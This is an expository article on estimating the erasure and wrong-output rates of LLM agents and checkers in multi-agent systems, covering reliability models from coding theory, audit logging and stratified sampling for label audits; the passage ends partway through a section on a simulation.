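# Measuring how often LLM agents and their checkers are wrong before designing with a reliability model

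## What a reliability model assumes about LLM workers and checkers

A multi-agent LLM system splits one task among several large language models (LLMs) and the software around them. Some of the models are workers, each of which drafts a piece of the solution or gives a verdict on a single claim. Other components are checkers, which pass or fail the workers' output. A checker can be another LLM or ordinary software, such as a test suite or the kernel of a proof assistant, a small program that accepts a formal proof only if every step follows the rules of the logic. *Humanize Olympiad Agents* (2026) uses both kinds of checker. One LLM writes a candidate solution to an olympiad problem, a second reviews it for cheating or a misread problem, and the kernel of the proof assistant Lean checks whether the candidate proves the stated theorem.

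Any of these parts can fail to produce a usable output. A worker may abstain or time out, a test environment may crash, or one agent may pass the next a file that the second agent can't parse. A missing or unusable output is an erasure, and every other output is a surviving output, even if it is wrong. A checker's "fail" also survives, because a test suite that runs to the end and rejects a program has given a verdict.

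A reliability model takes the failure rates of the parts and computes a failure rate for the whole. Designers want one to compare designs before paying for a large benchmark run. They need to decide how many workers should attempt each piece, which checks should cover which pieces, and whether money for one improvement should go to a better checker or more workers. The arrangement of checks can matter a good deal even when the budget stays the same. In *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026), which uses LLM checkers to vet synthetic websites for training agents, a coordinated set of checks raised the share of feasible tasks from 70.4% to 87.4% on nearly the same token budget as a single LLM checker.

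*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) divides a fixed budget at each handoff among a summary, the next agent's own work, a checker and one retry. In its model, the checker is worth including whenever the checked step fails no more often than an unchecked agent that spent the same tokens on its own work. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) studies how to divide money among checks with different prices when the reliability of one check is hidden and drifts. Its experiments are synthetic and call no LLMs.

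### Claims, checks and three kinds of erasure

In a June 2026 paper, Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik model a whole network of workers and checkers. Their analysis depends on an erasure-only model, which makes the strong assumption that an agent may fail to answer, but any answer it gives is correct.

The paper treats a task as a long list of linked claims, each either true or false, such as "this step follows from the last one" or "this module passes its tests". Each worker reports on one claim. Each checker covers a handful of claims and computes a fixed function of their actual truth values. An AND check passes only if every claim it covers is true. A parity check reports whether the number of true claims is odd or even. The paper also allows OR and implication, but most real checks are most naturally read as AND, since a proof kernel or a test suite passes a group of pieces only when all of them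 are correct.

Erasures enter at three places, each with its own rate. A worker may give no verdict on its claim, a checker may give no verdict on its group, and a message between two agents may get lost or arrive in a form the receiver cannot use. The paper proves that no single noise figure can replace these rates. In one calculation, the three rates add up to 0.50, of which silent workers contribute 0.40. If the remaining 0.10 is all lost messages, 33% of claims end up unresolved, compared with 15% if it is all silent checkers.

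The mathematics comes from error-correcting codes, which add redundant bits to a message so that a receiver can repair damage. Guruswami (2006), in *Iterative Decoding of Low-Density Parity Check Codes*, describes the two standard kinds of damage. On an erasure channel, each bit either arrives intact or is marked as missing. On a flip channel (the binary symmetric channel), every bit arrives, but some have the wrong value and nothing marks which ones. Low-density parity-check codes link the bits through many small parity constraints, and a decoder fills in a missing bit when it is the only one missing from a constraint. Guruswami notes that if decoding succeeds on the erasure channel, the result is certain to be correct, because the received bits contain no errors. *The Dynamic Phase Transition for Decoding Algorithms* gives the same reason for the channel's simplicity. The decoder can still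 get stuck when every remaining constraint involves at least two missing bits, but the bits it has already filled in are correct.

### A four-step proof

The paper's example shows how checks make up for silent workers. An LLM has written a four-step proof that the sum of two even numbers n and m is even. The first two steps write the numbers as n = 2k and m = 2j. Step 3 wrongly states that n + m = 2(k + j + 1), and step 4 concludes that n + m is even. Each step is labeled 1 if its inference is valid and 0 if it is not, so the true labels are 1, 1, 0, 1. Step 4 is labeled 1 because it follows from step 3 as written.

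Four agents each rule on one step. The paper calls them step checkers, but they count as workers here because each gives a verdict on a single claim. The workers on steps 1 and 2 report "valid", and those on steps 3 and 4 abstain. Three AND checks sit above them. The first, on steps 1, 2 and 3, fails. The second, on steps 2, 3 and 4, times out. The third, on steps 1 and 4, passes.

| Step | True label | Worker's output | What settles the step |
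|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | valid | its own worker |
| 2 | 1 | valid | its own worker |
| 3 | 0 | none | the first check fails, and steps 1 and 2 are already known to be valid |
| 4 | 1 | none | the third check passes |

The passing check is an AND over steps 1 and 4, so it can pass only if both are valid. This shows that step 4 is valid even without separate evidence for step 1. The failing check shows only that at least one of its three steps is bad. Step 3 must be the bad one because the other two are already known to be valid. Together the two checks establish whether each step is valid, although half the workers and one checker gave no verdict.

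Small changes would prevent this recovery. If the first check also times out, no working check covers step 3, so it stays open. If instead the worker on step 2 abstains as well, the first check fails with two unknown steps under it. Its failure doesn't show which step is at fault, so both stay open. If the first check finds the flaw but its message gets lost, step 3 also stays open. The remedy is to add or replace a checker in the first case, regroup the checks in the second, and repair the hand-over format in the third.

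### How density evolution predicts the unresolved share

With thousands of claims, nobody can trace the outcome by hand. Density evolution, a method from coding theory, tracks a proportion rather than each claim. *LDPC Code Design for Distributed Storage* (2017) describes it as a deterministic calculation of the fraction of erased nodes as decoding proceeds.

Parity checks are the simplest case. Suppose three checks cover each claim, each check covers six claims, 40% of workers abstain, and all checkers and messages work perfectly. A check can settle a claim only if the other five claims it covers are known, which happens with probability 0.6⁵, or about 8%, so a single check leaves the claim open 92% of the time. A claim stays open only if its own worker abstained and its checks all failed to settle it. The calculation counts only two of the three checks, because the message from a claim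 to a check must not depend on what that check sent earlier. The unresolved share after one round is therefore 0.40 × 0.92², or about 0.34. With fewer claims unresolved, each check is a little more likely to settle a claim in the next round, and the share falls to 0.31, then 0.28, and eventually to zero. If the share of workers who abstain exceeds about 43%, which coding theorists call the threshold, the unresolved share stalls above zero however many rounds follow.

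AND checks need separate calculations for true and false claims because a pass and a fail give different amounts of information. In one of the paper's settings, each claim is covered by three checks, and each check covers four claims. In this setting, 70% of claims are true, 20% of workers abstain, 5% of checkers give no verdict, and 5% of messages are lost in each direction. A check settles a true claim if the checker answers, the reply arrives, and the other three claims are true, which has a probability of 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.7³, or about 0.31. The probability that none of the three checks settles the claim is 0.69³, or about 0.33. Since 20% of workers abstain, roughly 6.6% of true claims remain unresolved (0.20 × 0.33). About 10% of false claims remain unresolved, because a failed check identifies a false claim only once the other three claims are known to be true. Over all claims, the checks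 reduce the unresolved share from 20% to a little under 8%.

Multiplying probabilities this way assumes that erasures occur independently and that the network has few short loops, so that evidence does not return to its source by another route. The paper tests the calculation by simulation. For parity checks, it varies the abstention rate from 20% to 55% and uses 30 random networks at each setting, with 200, 1,000 or 5,000 claims. The largest gap between the predicted and simulated shares of unresolved claims was 0.033, among the smallest networks. For AND checks, the gap was at most 0.003 at 5,000 claims. Networks deliberately filled with short loops left up to 4.7 times the predicted share unresolved. In all these runs, the simulator drew erasures independently at the assumed rates and never produced a wrong output, so the results are good evidence that the algebra is right but no evidence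 that LLM agents behave like the simulated ones.

The paper also maps existing kinds of systems onto the model. In Hilbert, a theorem prover that solves 99.2% of the problems in the miniF2F benchmark, proof steps become claims and Lean kernel calls become AND checks. In CodeR, which repairs software issues, test suite runs become the AND checks. The model did not predict either system's score, and the authors present the mappings as correspondences between architectures, not as validation. They exclude general debate between LLMs, where messages are sometimes confidently wrong. They advise testing the assumption that outputs are either exact or erased before using a mapping outside proof kernels and deterministic validators.

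### Soundness

The name for that assumption is soundness. Write Xᵢ for the true value of claim i, Aᵢ for the output of the worker on that claim, and Zₐ for the verdict of checker a, which computes the function fₐ. Then soundness requires:

- for every worker: if Aᵢ is not erased, then Aᵢ = Xᵢ;
- for every checker: if Zₐ is not erased, then Zₐ = fₐ(the true values of the claims that a covers).

Under the condition on checkers, a checker that fails a group of good steps is as unsound as one that passes a bad group.

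Under the soundness assumption, every message either leaves a claim open or carries its true value, so two messages can never contradict each other. Much of the paper depends on this, including its account of where recovery gets stuck and its proof that well-placed extra checks resolve the stuck claims. If outputs can be wrong as well as missing, those results no longer apply as they stand, and a designer needs an erasure-and-flip model instead.

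The four-step proof shows what can go wrong without this assumption. Suppose that only step 2 is flawed, so the true labels are 1, 0, 1, 1, but the worker on step 2 wrongly reports "valid". Everything else happens as before: the worker on step 1 reports "valid", the other two workers abstain, the first check correctly fails, the second times out, and the third passes. By the same reasoning, the system accepts step 2, concludes that step 3 is flawed, and returns 1, 1, 0, 1, with no label left undecided. One worker's mistake has made two of the four labels wrong, because the system combined the false report on step 2 with the correct failing check and mislabeled step 3 as well.

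### Why wrong outputs need labels

The two runs of the proof leave identical logs, with the same verdicts, abstentions and time-out, so no analysis of the logs could tell them apart. A contradiction in the logs would prove that at least one output was false, because sound outputs never conflict, but the second run contains no contradiction.

Erasures are much easier to count. A time-out, a crash, a missing dependency or an explicit "cannot determine" is logged, so each role's erasure rate is the number of these events divided by its number of attempts. The paper warns against counting a completed "fail" as a missing verdict. Measuring message loss takes a small experiment in which one role sends another artifacts already known to be good, and the experimenter counts how many the receiver can parse.

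A wrong output triggers no such event. Stoica (2026), in slides on debugging AI agents, traces the difficulty to specifications: LLMs rarely come with a clear and complete one, so it is hard to know that an error has occurred at all. Somebody has to compare the output with the truth. An audit does this for a sample of surviving outputs, using a standard that people have reason to trust, such as expert review, to label each one correct or wrong. Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik reduce the result to two ratios (their equation 68), one for each worker role r and one for each checker role s:

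- δ̂ᵣ = wrong surviving outputs of worker role r ÷ all surviving outputs of worker role r
- δ̂ₛ = wrong surviving outputs of checker role s ÷ all surviving outputs of checker role s

These ratios estimate the wrong-output rate, δ. They exclude erased outputs from both the numerator and the denominator, so a worker that abstains on nine claims out of ten and gets the tenth wrong has a wrong-output rate of 100%. The authors consider the erasure-only model appropriate only when both ratios are negligible compared with the designer's target reliability.

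*QED* (2026), which presents a multi-agent system for proving open mathematical problems, reports a small audit of this sort. An LLM checker examined 214 candidate proofs from 18 research projects and passed 17. Experts in the relevant fields then reviewed those 17 and accepted them all. This is encouraging for an LLM checker on hard material, but 17 labels cannot rule out an error rate of several percent. The labels also cover only proofs that the checker passed. Estimating the checker's ratio in equation 68, which also counts wrong rejections, would require labels on a sample of the proofs it failed.

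## Defining a wrong output and choosing what to count

The experts who reviewed the 17 proofs for *QED* had a fairly clear question to answer, since a proof is either valid or invalid. Most LLM output is harder to label. A patch can pass its tests without fixing the bug, and a run can time out after saving the right answer. The people planning an audit have to decide how to count such cases before labeling starts, because different choices can produce very different wrong-output rates from the same log.

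### The standard of correctness

Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik (2026), in *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents*, define "correct" relative to the validator, the standard the system itself applies to each claim. For generated code, a claim should mean "this artifact satisfies this local validator", because a finite test suite cannot certify that the code does what it should. Under that definition, a test suite that runs properly can hardly give a wrong verdict, so soundness is almost guaranteed. However, the model then predicts only how many test outcomes the system will resolve, not how many patches work.

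Suppose 100 patches pass their tests, and a reviewer finds that 12 of them don't fix the reported bug. The wrong-output rate is 0% if the standard is "passes the tests" and 12% if it is "fixes the bug". A designer who wants at most 1% of delivered patches to leave the bug unfixed needs the 12% figure.

*Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) re-ran 30 performance fixes that coding agents had written and maintainers had merged. If a fix is right whenever a maintainer accepts it, none of the 30 is wrong. If it must make the software faster, 30% are wrong, because nine brought no significant gain or slowed the software down. If it must deliver the improvement it claims, 40% are wrong, because three more fell short of that. The study included only fixes that changed a test, so these percentages don't describe merged fixes in general.

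The standard also has to cover everything the user depends on. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) tests agents that work in customer-management software. For four systems, grading only the final reply overstated success by 10.5 to 11 percentage points compared with a strict standard that also checked the agent's actions and the state it left behind.

It helps to write the standard as a question an auditor can answer yes or no. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) lists four questions for a security patch. Does the code still build? Does it run without crashing on the input known to have crashed it? Do the existing regression tests still pass? Does the patch behave as the developer intended on inputs close to the bug? A patch can pass the first three checks and fail the fourth.

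When quality is a matter of degree, the cut-off is part of the standard. *EverydayBench* (2026) passes a piece of digital work that scores at least 85% overall with no rubric component below 3, so a report can pass even if one of its cited pages is unavailable. *ShellBench* (2026) fails a run if any criterion fails, and also counts a run as not passing if the judge finds a criterion ambiguous. In an audit, it is better to label undecided outputs separately and compute the rate twice, counting them first as correct and then as wrong. If 200 surviving outputs include 4 wrong and 6 undecided ones, δ lies between 2% and 5%.

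The standard should match the instructions the workers received. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark for coding agents. In 57% of the defective tasks, the grading code didn't match the instructions. One task's grading code required the agent to preserve a database file byte for byte, but the instructions never mentioned this. An auditor who applied that rule would label some outputs wrong even though the agent had followed its instructions.

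### Erased or surviving

Counting an erased output as surviving, or the reverse, distorts both the erasure rate, ε, and the wrong-output rate, δ. Suppose a checker receives 1,000 calls, times out on 100, and returns "pass" on 600 and "fail" on 300. An audit of all 900 verdicts finds 15 wrong passes and 3 wrong fails. (A later section treats these two kinds of error separately.) For 70 of the 100 time-outs, the correct verdict would have been "pass".

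| How the log treats the calls | Erasure rate (ε) | Wrong-output rate (δ) |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly | 100/1,000 = 10% | 18/900 = 2% |
| Completed fails as erasures | 400/1,000 = 40% | 15/600 = 2.5% |
| Time-outs as fails | 0/1,000 = 0% | 88/1,000 = 8.8% |

The mistake in the last row has happened on a public leaderboard. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, examined a benchmark in which agents change flight reservations for simulated customers. The grading code ran only if the conversation formally ended, and one general-purpose agent often closed its conversations in a way that did not trigger the code. Only 51% of its episodes received a grade, and the leaderboard stored the rest as failures. When Liu graded them by the benchmark's own rule, the agent's accuracy on tasks that touch the database rose from 0.30 to 0.43, which closed a 13-point gap to a purpose-built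 agent. Much of that gain came from tasks that an agent passes by leaving the database unchanged. On tasks that require a change to the database, accuracy rose from 0.28 to 0.33, and all 23 of the newly passing episodes contained the required change.

Published pass rates usually can't supply ε and δ, because benchmarks treat missing outputs differently. *GDP.xlsx* (2026), a benchmark of spreadsheet work, excludes time-outs from its pass rate. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), a benchmark of making programs faster, counts them as failures. If 100 attempts produce 72 correct outputs, 8 wrong ones and 20 time-outs, the pass rate is 90% by the first rule and 72% by the second. A designer needs both ε, which is 20% here, and δ, which is 10%, but neither pass rate alone is enough to work out both. *EverydayBench* repeats interrupted attempts until one finishes cleanly, which removes erasures from the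 results.

A designer has to count runs lost to an API outage, because the output is missing whatever the cause. Researchers comparing models can reasonably ignore these runs, since the model didn't cause the outage. The losses can be large. *Accelerate Bench* scored 768 runs but left another 215 unscored because API calls still failed after every retry, and 108 because the infrastructure cancelled them. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) makes such losses visible by reporting coverage, the number of scored runs divided by the number planned, which was 2,062 of 2,073 in its additional experiments. It still scores an agent that exhausts its budget as unsuccessful.

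An audit also needs a rule for handling retries. The software behind *SWE-Clar* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that must clarify a client's requirements, retries after an execution error up to five times before recording a failure. An audit run with five retries will show fewer erasures than a deployed system with none. The simplest rule is to count the erasures that remain after the retries the deployed system would make.

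A run that times out may still leave a usable output. In *InfraBench* (2026), which tests agents on infrastructure operations, the verifier still runs after a time-out. *When Agents Fail* (2026) accepts a valid result from one of its benchmarks even if the backend crashes afterwards. An audit can likewise treat an output as having survived if the next component would have received it in usable form. The audit should also record the time limit, because it can affect the results. Buchanan and colleagues found that time-outs accounted for more than half of failed trials, and that a longer limit closed a 20-point gap between two harnesses (the software that gives a model its tools) running the same model.

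Units are also easy to mix up. *Reliable Evaluation of AI Agents for Investment Research* (2026) has 186 records, one for each pairing of agent and task, and 236 assessments that went to an independent judge. One record can contain several assessments, so dividing assessments by records would give a referral rate of 127%. The paper avoids this by giving each rate its own denominator.

### Answers that a parser repairs

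Whether an LLM's response is erased or survives also depends on the parser, the code that extracts an answer from it. Suppose 100 of 1,000 responses are malformed, and 9 of the 900 well-formed ones are wrong. A strict parser discards the malformed responses, so ε is 10% and δ is 1%. Given the same responses, a repairing parser extracts answers from 80 of the malformed ones, but 20 of those answers are wrong, so ε is 2% and δ is 29/980, or about 3%.

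*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) compared both kinds of parser. The paper's system, MAKER, solved a Towers of Hanoi puzzle that takes more than a million moves. For each move, it sampled answers until one was three votes ahead of every other. With the repairing parser, the first two votes were both wrong on more moves, which fits the authors' suspicion that a badly formatted answer often signals confused reasoning.

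Their formula for the number of calls has separate terms for the two rates. Each step takes about k/(v(2p − 1)) calls, where k is the lead a winning answer needs, v = 1 − ε is the probability that an answer is valid, and p = 1 − δ is the probability that a valid answer is correct. With the numbers above and a 95% chance of completing a million steps without error, the strict parser needs a lead of 4 and about 4.5 calls per step, while the repairing parser needs a lead of 5 and about 5.4 calls. Repairing answers therefore increases the total number of calls in this example, even though it wastes fewer responses. The formula assumes independent errors, and the repeated wrong votes in MAKER suggest that this is optimistic.

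The audit should use the same parser and length limit as the deployed system. Meyerson and colleagues first estimated error rates with the repairing parser and a limit of 2,048 tokens, then ran the full task with the strict parser and a limit of 750. Errors rose steeply in responses longer than about 700 tokens, so the estimates probably overstated the error rate in the full run. Auditing with the strict setup and deploying the looser one would have made the system look better than it was.

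A malformed answer could count as either a worker's erasure or a lost message, but counting it as both would overstate the losses. A reasonable rule is to count it as an erasure if no receiver can use it, and as a lost message if some receivers can use it and others can't.

### From surviving outputs to all outputs

Equation 68 gives the share of surviving outputs that are wrong. An erasure-and-flip model needs the share of all outputs, including erased ones. The conversion is:

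- correct: (1 − ε)(1 − δ)
- wrong: (1 − ε)δ
- erased: ε

If ε is 20% and δ is 2% of the surviving outputs, then 78.4% of all outputs are correct, 1.6% are wrong and 20% are missing. The conversion from 2% to 1.6% is easy to skip because Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik use δ for the share of survivors that are wrong in equation 68, but for the share of all outputs that are wrong when they sketch the erasure-and-flip model. Treating 2% as a share of all outputs would overstate wrong outputs by a quarter. For a worker that abstains nine times out of ten, the same mistake would overstate them tenfold.

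The share of all outputs that are wrong can also fall without any gain in accuracy. If the same worker starts to abstain 60% of the time and δ stays at 2%, only 0.8% of all outputs are wrong, but its answers are no more trustworthy than before. An audit report should therefore give ε and δ separately.

The sketched model also has a rate for messages that arrive with the wrong content, for example because a reformatting step changed the claim. Equation 68 doesn't measure this rate. Experimenters can measure it in the experiment that counts lost messages by also comparing what the receiver parsed with what the sender sent.

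### Outputs used more than once

Some outputs affect the system more than others. In a proof, many later checks may cover one lemma, while only one covers a routine calculation. Suppose a system produces 100 outputs. It uses 90 of them once each, and 1% of those are wrong. It uses the other 10 ten times each, and 5% of those are wrong. On average, 1.4% of the outputs are wrong (0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4 of 100), but 3.1% of the uses involve a wrong output (0.9 + 5 = 5.9 of 190).

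In general, let Dᵢ be the number of checks that use output i, and let Wᵢ be 1 if that output is wrong and 0 if it is correct. Summing over surviving outputs:

δ per use = Σ DᵢWᵢ ÷ Σ Dᵢ

This weighting comes from Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik, who apply it to a different quantity, the share of claims that are true. A socket is their term for a point where a claim attaches to a check. Density evolution samples claims through their sockets, so a claim with ten sockets counts ten times. Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik advise using the weighted share if claims with many sockets are systematically harder. They do not extend this to wrong outputs, but the same reasoning applies, because a wrong output that ten checks use enters the calculation ten times.

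The rate per use is therefore the better input for a model that follows messages, while the rate per output simply measures what share of answers are wrong. The two rates are equal if heavily used outputs are wrong as often as the rest, or if all outputs are used the same number of times, as in the four-step proof, where each step belongs to exactly two checks. If the rates differ much, the designer can treat the heavily used outputs as a separate role, which also avoids hiding a 5% error rate in an average.

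### Separate rates for roles, versions and task types

An average error rate across different kinds of output holds only for the mix that was measured. Suppose a worker is wrong on 1% of routine claims and 8% of hard ones. If 10% of the audited claims are hard, the measured error rate is 1.7%. If a new design sent the same worker equal numbers of both, the rate would be 4.5%. Designers use reliability models to compare changes like this, so they need separate rates for routine and hard claims. They also need separate rates for each role and model version.

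Results also depend on which versions of the checker and the labelling standard are used. Liu regraded 800 saved conversations from τ²-bench, another customer-service benchmark, under revised criteria. This flipped 77 results and changed models' scores by between −7 and +2.5 points. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that the computing setup can also shift scores on coding benchmarks by several percentage points.

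Splitting the data leaves fewer labels for estimating each rate, so splitting makes sense only where the rates plausibly differ or the new design would change the mix.

### What the audit log should record

These choices determine what the log has to contain for each output, including the erased ones.

| Record | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Task, task type, role, and model and prompt version | Separate rates |
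| The exact claim or, for a checker, the claims covered and the rule applied | Fixes what the output is about |
| Raw output, parsed output and any repair | Shows the parser's effect on ε and δ |
| Status: surviving, or erased with the reason | Denominators |
| For a checker, "pass" or "fail" | Keeps a completed fail apart from a missing verdict |
| Number of retries, time and memory limits, and computing environment | Shows which setup the rates describe |
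| Checks or agents that used the output | Rate per use |
| Component that wrote each logged action | Keeps the worker's actions apart from the checker's |
| Checker version | Reveals changes in how the system passes and fails work |
| Label (correct, wrong or undecided), labeller and version of the standard | Numerator of δ |

The row on who wrote each action is needed because a record can attribute the grader's actions to the agent. Liu found this error in 68% of 2,334 archived airline records. In 58 of them, the agent had made no tool calls, yet the record showed the complete reference solution. An auditor who relied on such a record could label as correct the output of an agent that had done nothing.

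## Drawing the audit sample

A log kept this way may hold tens of thousands of surviving outputs, but people can usually label only a few hundred. The share of wrong outputs among those few hundred is a fair estimate for the whole log only if auditors choose them at random. The simplest design is a simple random sample, in which every output has the same probability of selection. Auditors can also give some outputs a higher probability than others, provided they know every probability and none is zero.

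Reviewers often look first at suspicious outputs. Husain and Shankar (2025), in *How can I efficiently sample production traces for review?*, recommend targeted searches to find rare failures, but advise keeping some random traces (records of single runs) in every batch. Negative feedback misses problems that users don't report, and classifiers tend to find the kinds of failure their builders already knew about.

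The error rate among suspicious cases can be far from the overall rate. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) used disagreement among models to pick out questions in cybersecurity benchmarks whose official answers might be wrong. An automated verifier checked 998 of these questions and confirmed an error in 23.8%. They warn that this figure measures how well the flagging worked, not the benchmarks' overall error rate.

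Complaints are a poor guide even to trends. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) estimate the daily share of Pinterest views that go to content that breaks a policy. That share correlates only weakly with confirmed user reports.

### Auditing only what a checker passed

Suppose a worker gets 100 of 1,000 claims wrong, and a checker passes all 900 correct outputs and 20 of the wrong ones. Auditors who label only passed outputs will find that 20 of 920, or 2.2%, are wrong. That is the error rate for what the system delivers, but the worker's own error rate is 10%. A designer who entered 2.2% for the worker and then added the checker to the model would count the checker's benefit twice.

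Estimates of the checker's error rates are also biased. Medical researchers call this verification bias, and Begg and Greenes published a standard correction in 1983. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, illustrate the bias with a hypothetical cancer screening program in which doctors biopsy most patients with an abnormal scan but few of those with a normal one.

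| Scan | Patients | Biopsied | Cancers found | Estimated cancers among all patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

Among the biopsied patients, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. Scaling each row up to all its patients corrects this to 67 of 117, or 57%. If an abnormal scan stands for a checker's "fail" and a cancer for a wrong output, the false-pass rate is 9% before the correction and 43% after it.

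The correction works only if, within each row, the choice of whom to biopsy was unrelated to who was ill. According to *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*, even the share of positive results that are correct becomes unreliable if doctors also used other information about the patient to make that choice. The same happens if engineers audit the passes they already doubted. The correction also depends heavily on a few missed cases. If biopsies had found cancer in two of the 40 patients with normal scans instead of five, the corrected figure would be 77%, and if they had found none, it would be 100%.

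### Weighting by group size

Auditors can use what they know and still sample randomly. Suppose a worker attaches a confidence score to each of 10,000 surviving outputs. Of the 9,000 high-confidence outputs, 0.5% are wrong, and of the 1,000 low-confidence ones, 10% are wrong. That makes 45 + 100 = 145 wrong outputs, so the true rate is 1.45%. Auditing only the low-confidence group would suggest a rate of 10%.

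Suppose auditors label 100 randomly chosen outputs from each group. On average, they find 0.5 wrong outputs in the first group and 10 in the second. Pooling the labels gives an error rate of 10.5/200, or 5.25%, which is too high because low-confidence outputs make up half the sample but only a tenth of the log. Weighting each group's error rate by its share of the log gives 0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.45%.

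This is the stratified estimator. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, state it for accuracy, and it works the same way for wrong outputs. If group j contains Nⱼ of the N outputs, and auditors label nⱼ of them and find a share δ̂ⱼ wrong, then:

- δ̂ = Σ (Nⱼ/N) δ̂ⱼ
- Var(δ̂) = Σ (Nⱼ/N)² (1 − nⱼ/Nⱼ) Sⱼ²/nⱼ

Here Sⱼ² is the variance of the labels within group j, roughly δⱼ(1 − δⱼ). It is largest when half the group is wrong and close to zero when almost everything in the group is right. The factor 1 − nⱼ/Nⱼ is zero when auditors label the whole group, because nothing is left to estimate.

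The estimate is right on average, but a single audit can be far off. In about 60% of audits with 100 labels per group, the high-confidence sample will contain no wrong outputs, and the estimate will be near 1%. One wrong output in that sample raises the estimate by 0.9 percentage points.

Inverse-probability weighting extends the method to samples in which each output has its own probability of selection. Penn State's *Unequal Probability Sampling*, a statistics course page, gives the standard form, the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. If πᵢ is the probability that output i enters the sample, and Wᵢ is again 1 for a wrong output and 0 for a correct one, then, summing over the sampled outputs:

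δ̂ = (1/N) Σ Wᵢ/πᵢ

In the example, each high-confidence output had a 1 in 90 chance of selection, so each wrong one in the sample counts as 90. Each wrong low-confidence output in the sample counts as 10. The expected estimate is 0.5 × 90 + 10 × 10 = 145, which equals the true number of wrong outputs.

The rate per use needs the same weights, because heavily used outputs may have been more likely to be selected. It becomes Σ DᵢWᵢ/πᵢ ÷ Σ Dᵢ/πᵢ, where Dᵢ is the number of checks that use output i. Dobi and colleagues use this kind of ratio at Pinterest, with views instead of uses.

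### Dividing the labels among groups

Proportional allocation gives each group the same share of the labels as it has of the outputs. Neyman allocation minimizes the variance by making nⱼ proportional to Nⱼ × Sⱼ, so that large groups with mixed results get the most labels. For 200 labels in the worked example, the variance formula gives:

| Design | High-confidence labels | Low-confidence labels | Wrong outputs found, on average | Standard error (points) |
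|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | about 180 | about 20 | 2.9 | 0.84 |
| Proportional | 180 | 20 | 2.9 | 0.81 |
| Equal | 100 | 100 | 10.5 | 0.69 |
| Neyman | 136 | 64 | 7.1 | 0.65 |

Lecture slides by Zhu (2023) explain that proportional allocation is almost always more precise than a simple random sample because it removes the part of the variance that comes from differences between the groups' averages. Here that part is only about 6% of the variance, because most outputs in both groups are correct. Equal allocation finds the largest number of wrong outputs, but Neyman allocation is more precise because it leaves less uncertainty about the 9,000 high-confidence outputs.

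Neyman allocation depends on the error rate in each group, which the audit is supposed to measure. Choi and colleagues describe a two-stage version that begins with a pilot of 10 labels per group. They add half an error and half a correct answer to each group's pilot results, so that a group with no errors doesn't appear to have zero variance, and use the adjusted rates to divide the remaining labels. In the worked example, a typical pilot would find no errors in the high-confidence group and one in the low-confidence group. The final split would then be about 162 to 38, which is closer to proportional than to Neyman allocation, because ten labels are too few to tell an error rate of 0.5% from one of 5%.

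Pooling the pilot labels with the later ones can bias the result, because the pilot's findings determined how many later labels each group received. Choi and colleagues avoid this by counting the pilot outputs as known and estimating the rest of each group from the later labels alone.

Larger pilots can be worth the labels they use. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026), which audits labels an LLM assigned to postings, used 30% of its labels for a proportional pilot and allocated the rest by Neyman's rule. Compared with proportional allocation, this design cut the variance of one of the paper's main estimates by 21% to 42% when the LLM's label was used alone, and by 6% to 19% with a better label.

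Using automatic scores instead of a pilot to set the allocation can either reduce or increase error. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, tested this on 19 question-answering systems, using human judgments of whether the cited evidence supported each answer. Compared with proportional allocation over the same ten score groups, it reduced the mean squared error for 13 systems, by as much as 49.5%, but raised it by 71.7% for another. Answers in that system's top group scored close to 1, so the method cut the group's share from 25 labels to 5, even though people accepted only 77% of those answers.

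Liu and colleagues recommend starting with proportional allocation within score groups. They also found that making the automatic scores less extreme, which usually moved the allocation closer to proportional, reduced the error in 20 of 27 configurations. For an audit, this favors giving some extra labels to the groups where errors seem likely while keeping a substantial number in the large, confident group. Using too many groups can also increase the error. In one dataset, spreading 100 labels over 40 groups left 30 groups with only two labels each, and using half as many score groups gave a lower error.

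### Why confidence need not be calibrated

A model's confidence is calibrated if, for example, 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are correct. LLMs are often poorly calibrated. Choi and colleagues tested eight models on MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of questions about images, and all eight were overconfident on average, one by 59.6 percentage points.

Such errors don't bias a stratified audit, because it uses the confidence values only to assign outputs to groups and computes the estimate from the labels and group sizes. A model that reported 99% for one group and 98% for the other would work as well as one that reported 99.5% and 90%, provided the groups were the same.

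If the confidence scores don't help predict errors, the estimate is still right on average, but it can be less precise. If both groups in the worked example had an error rate of 1.45%, equal allocation would have a standard error of 1.08 points, compared with 0.84 for a simple random sample. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, 2026) proves a stronger result for a design in which an automatic labeler's scores help choose which comments people label. Because the sampling probabilities are known, the design's estimates of linear statistics, such as averages, stay unbiased even if the scores were chosen using the true answers to mislead the audit.

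### A simulation with 5,000 repeated audits

Choi and colleagues tested stratified auditing on GPT-5.5's answers to 8,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. The model rated the probability that each answer was correct on a scale from 1 to 100. They sorted the answers into five confidence bands and merged neighboring bands until each held at least 25 answers. The answer key put the model's accuracy at 80.54%, but they gave the estimator only the labels for the sampled answers. They repeated each audit 5,000 times and compared the estimates with the true accuracy.

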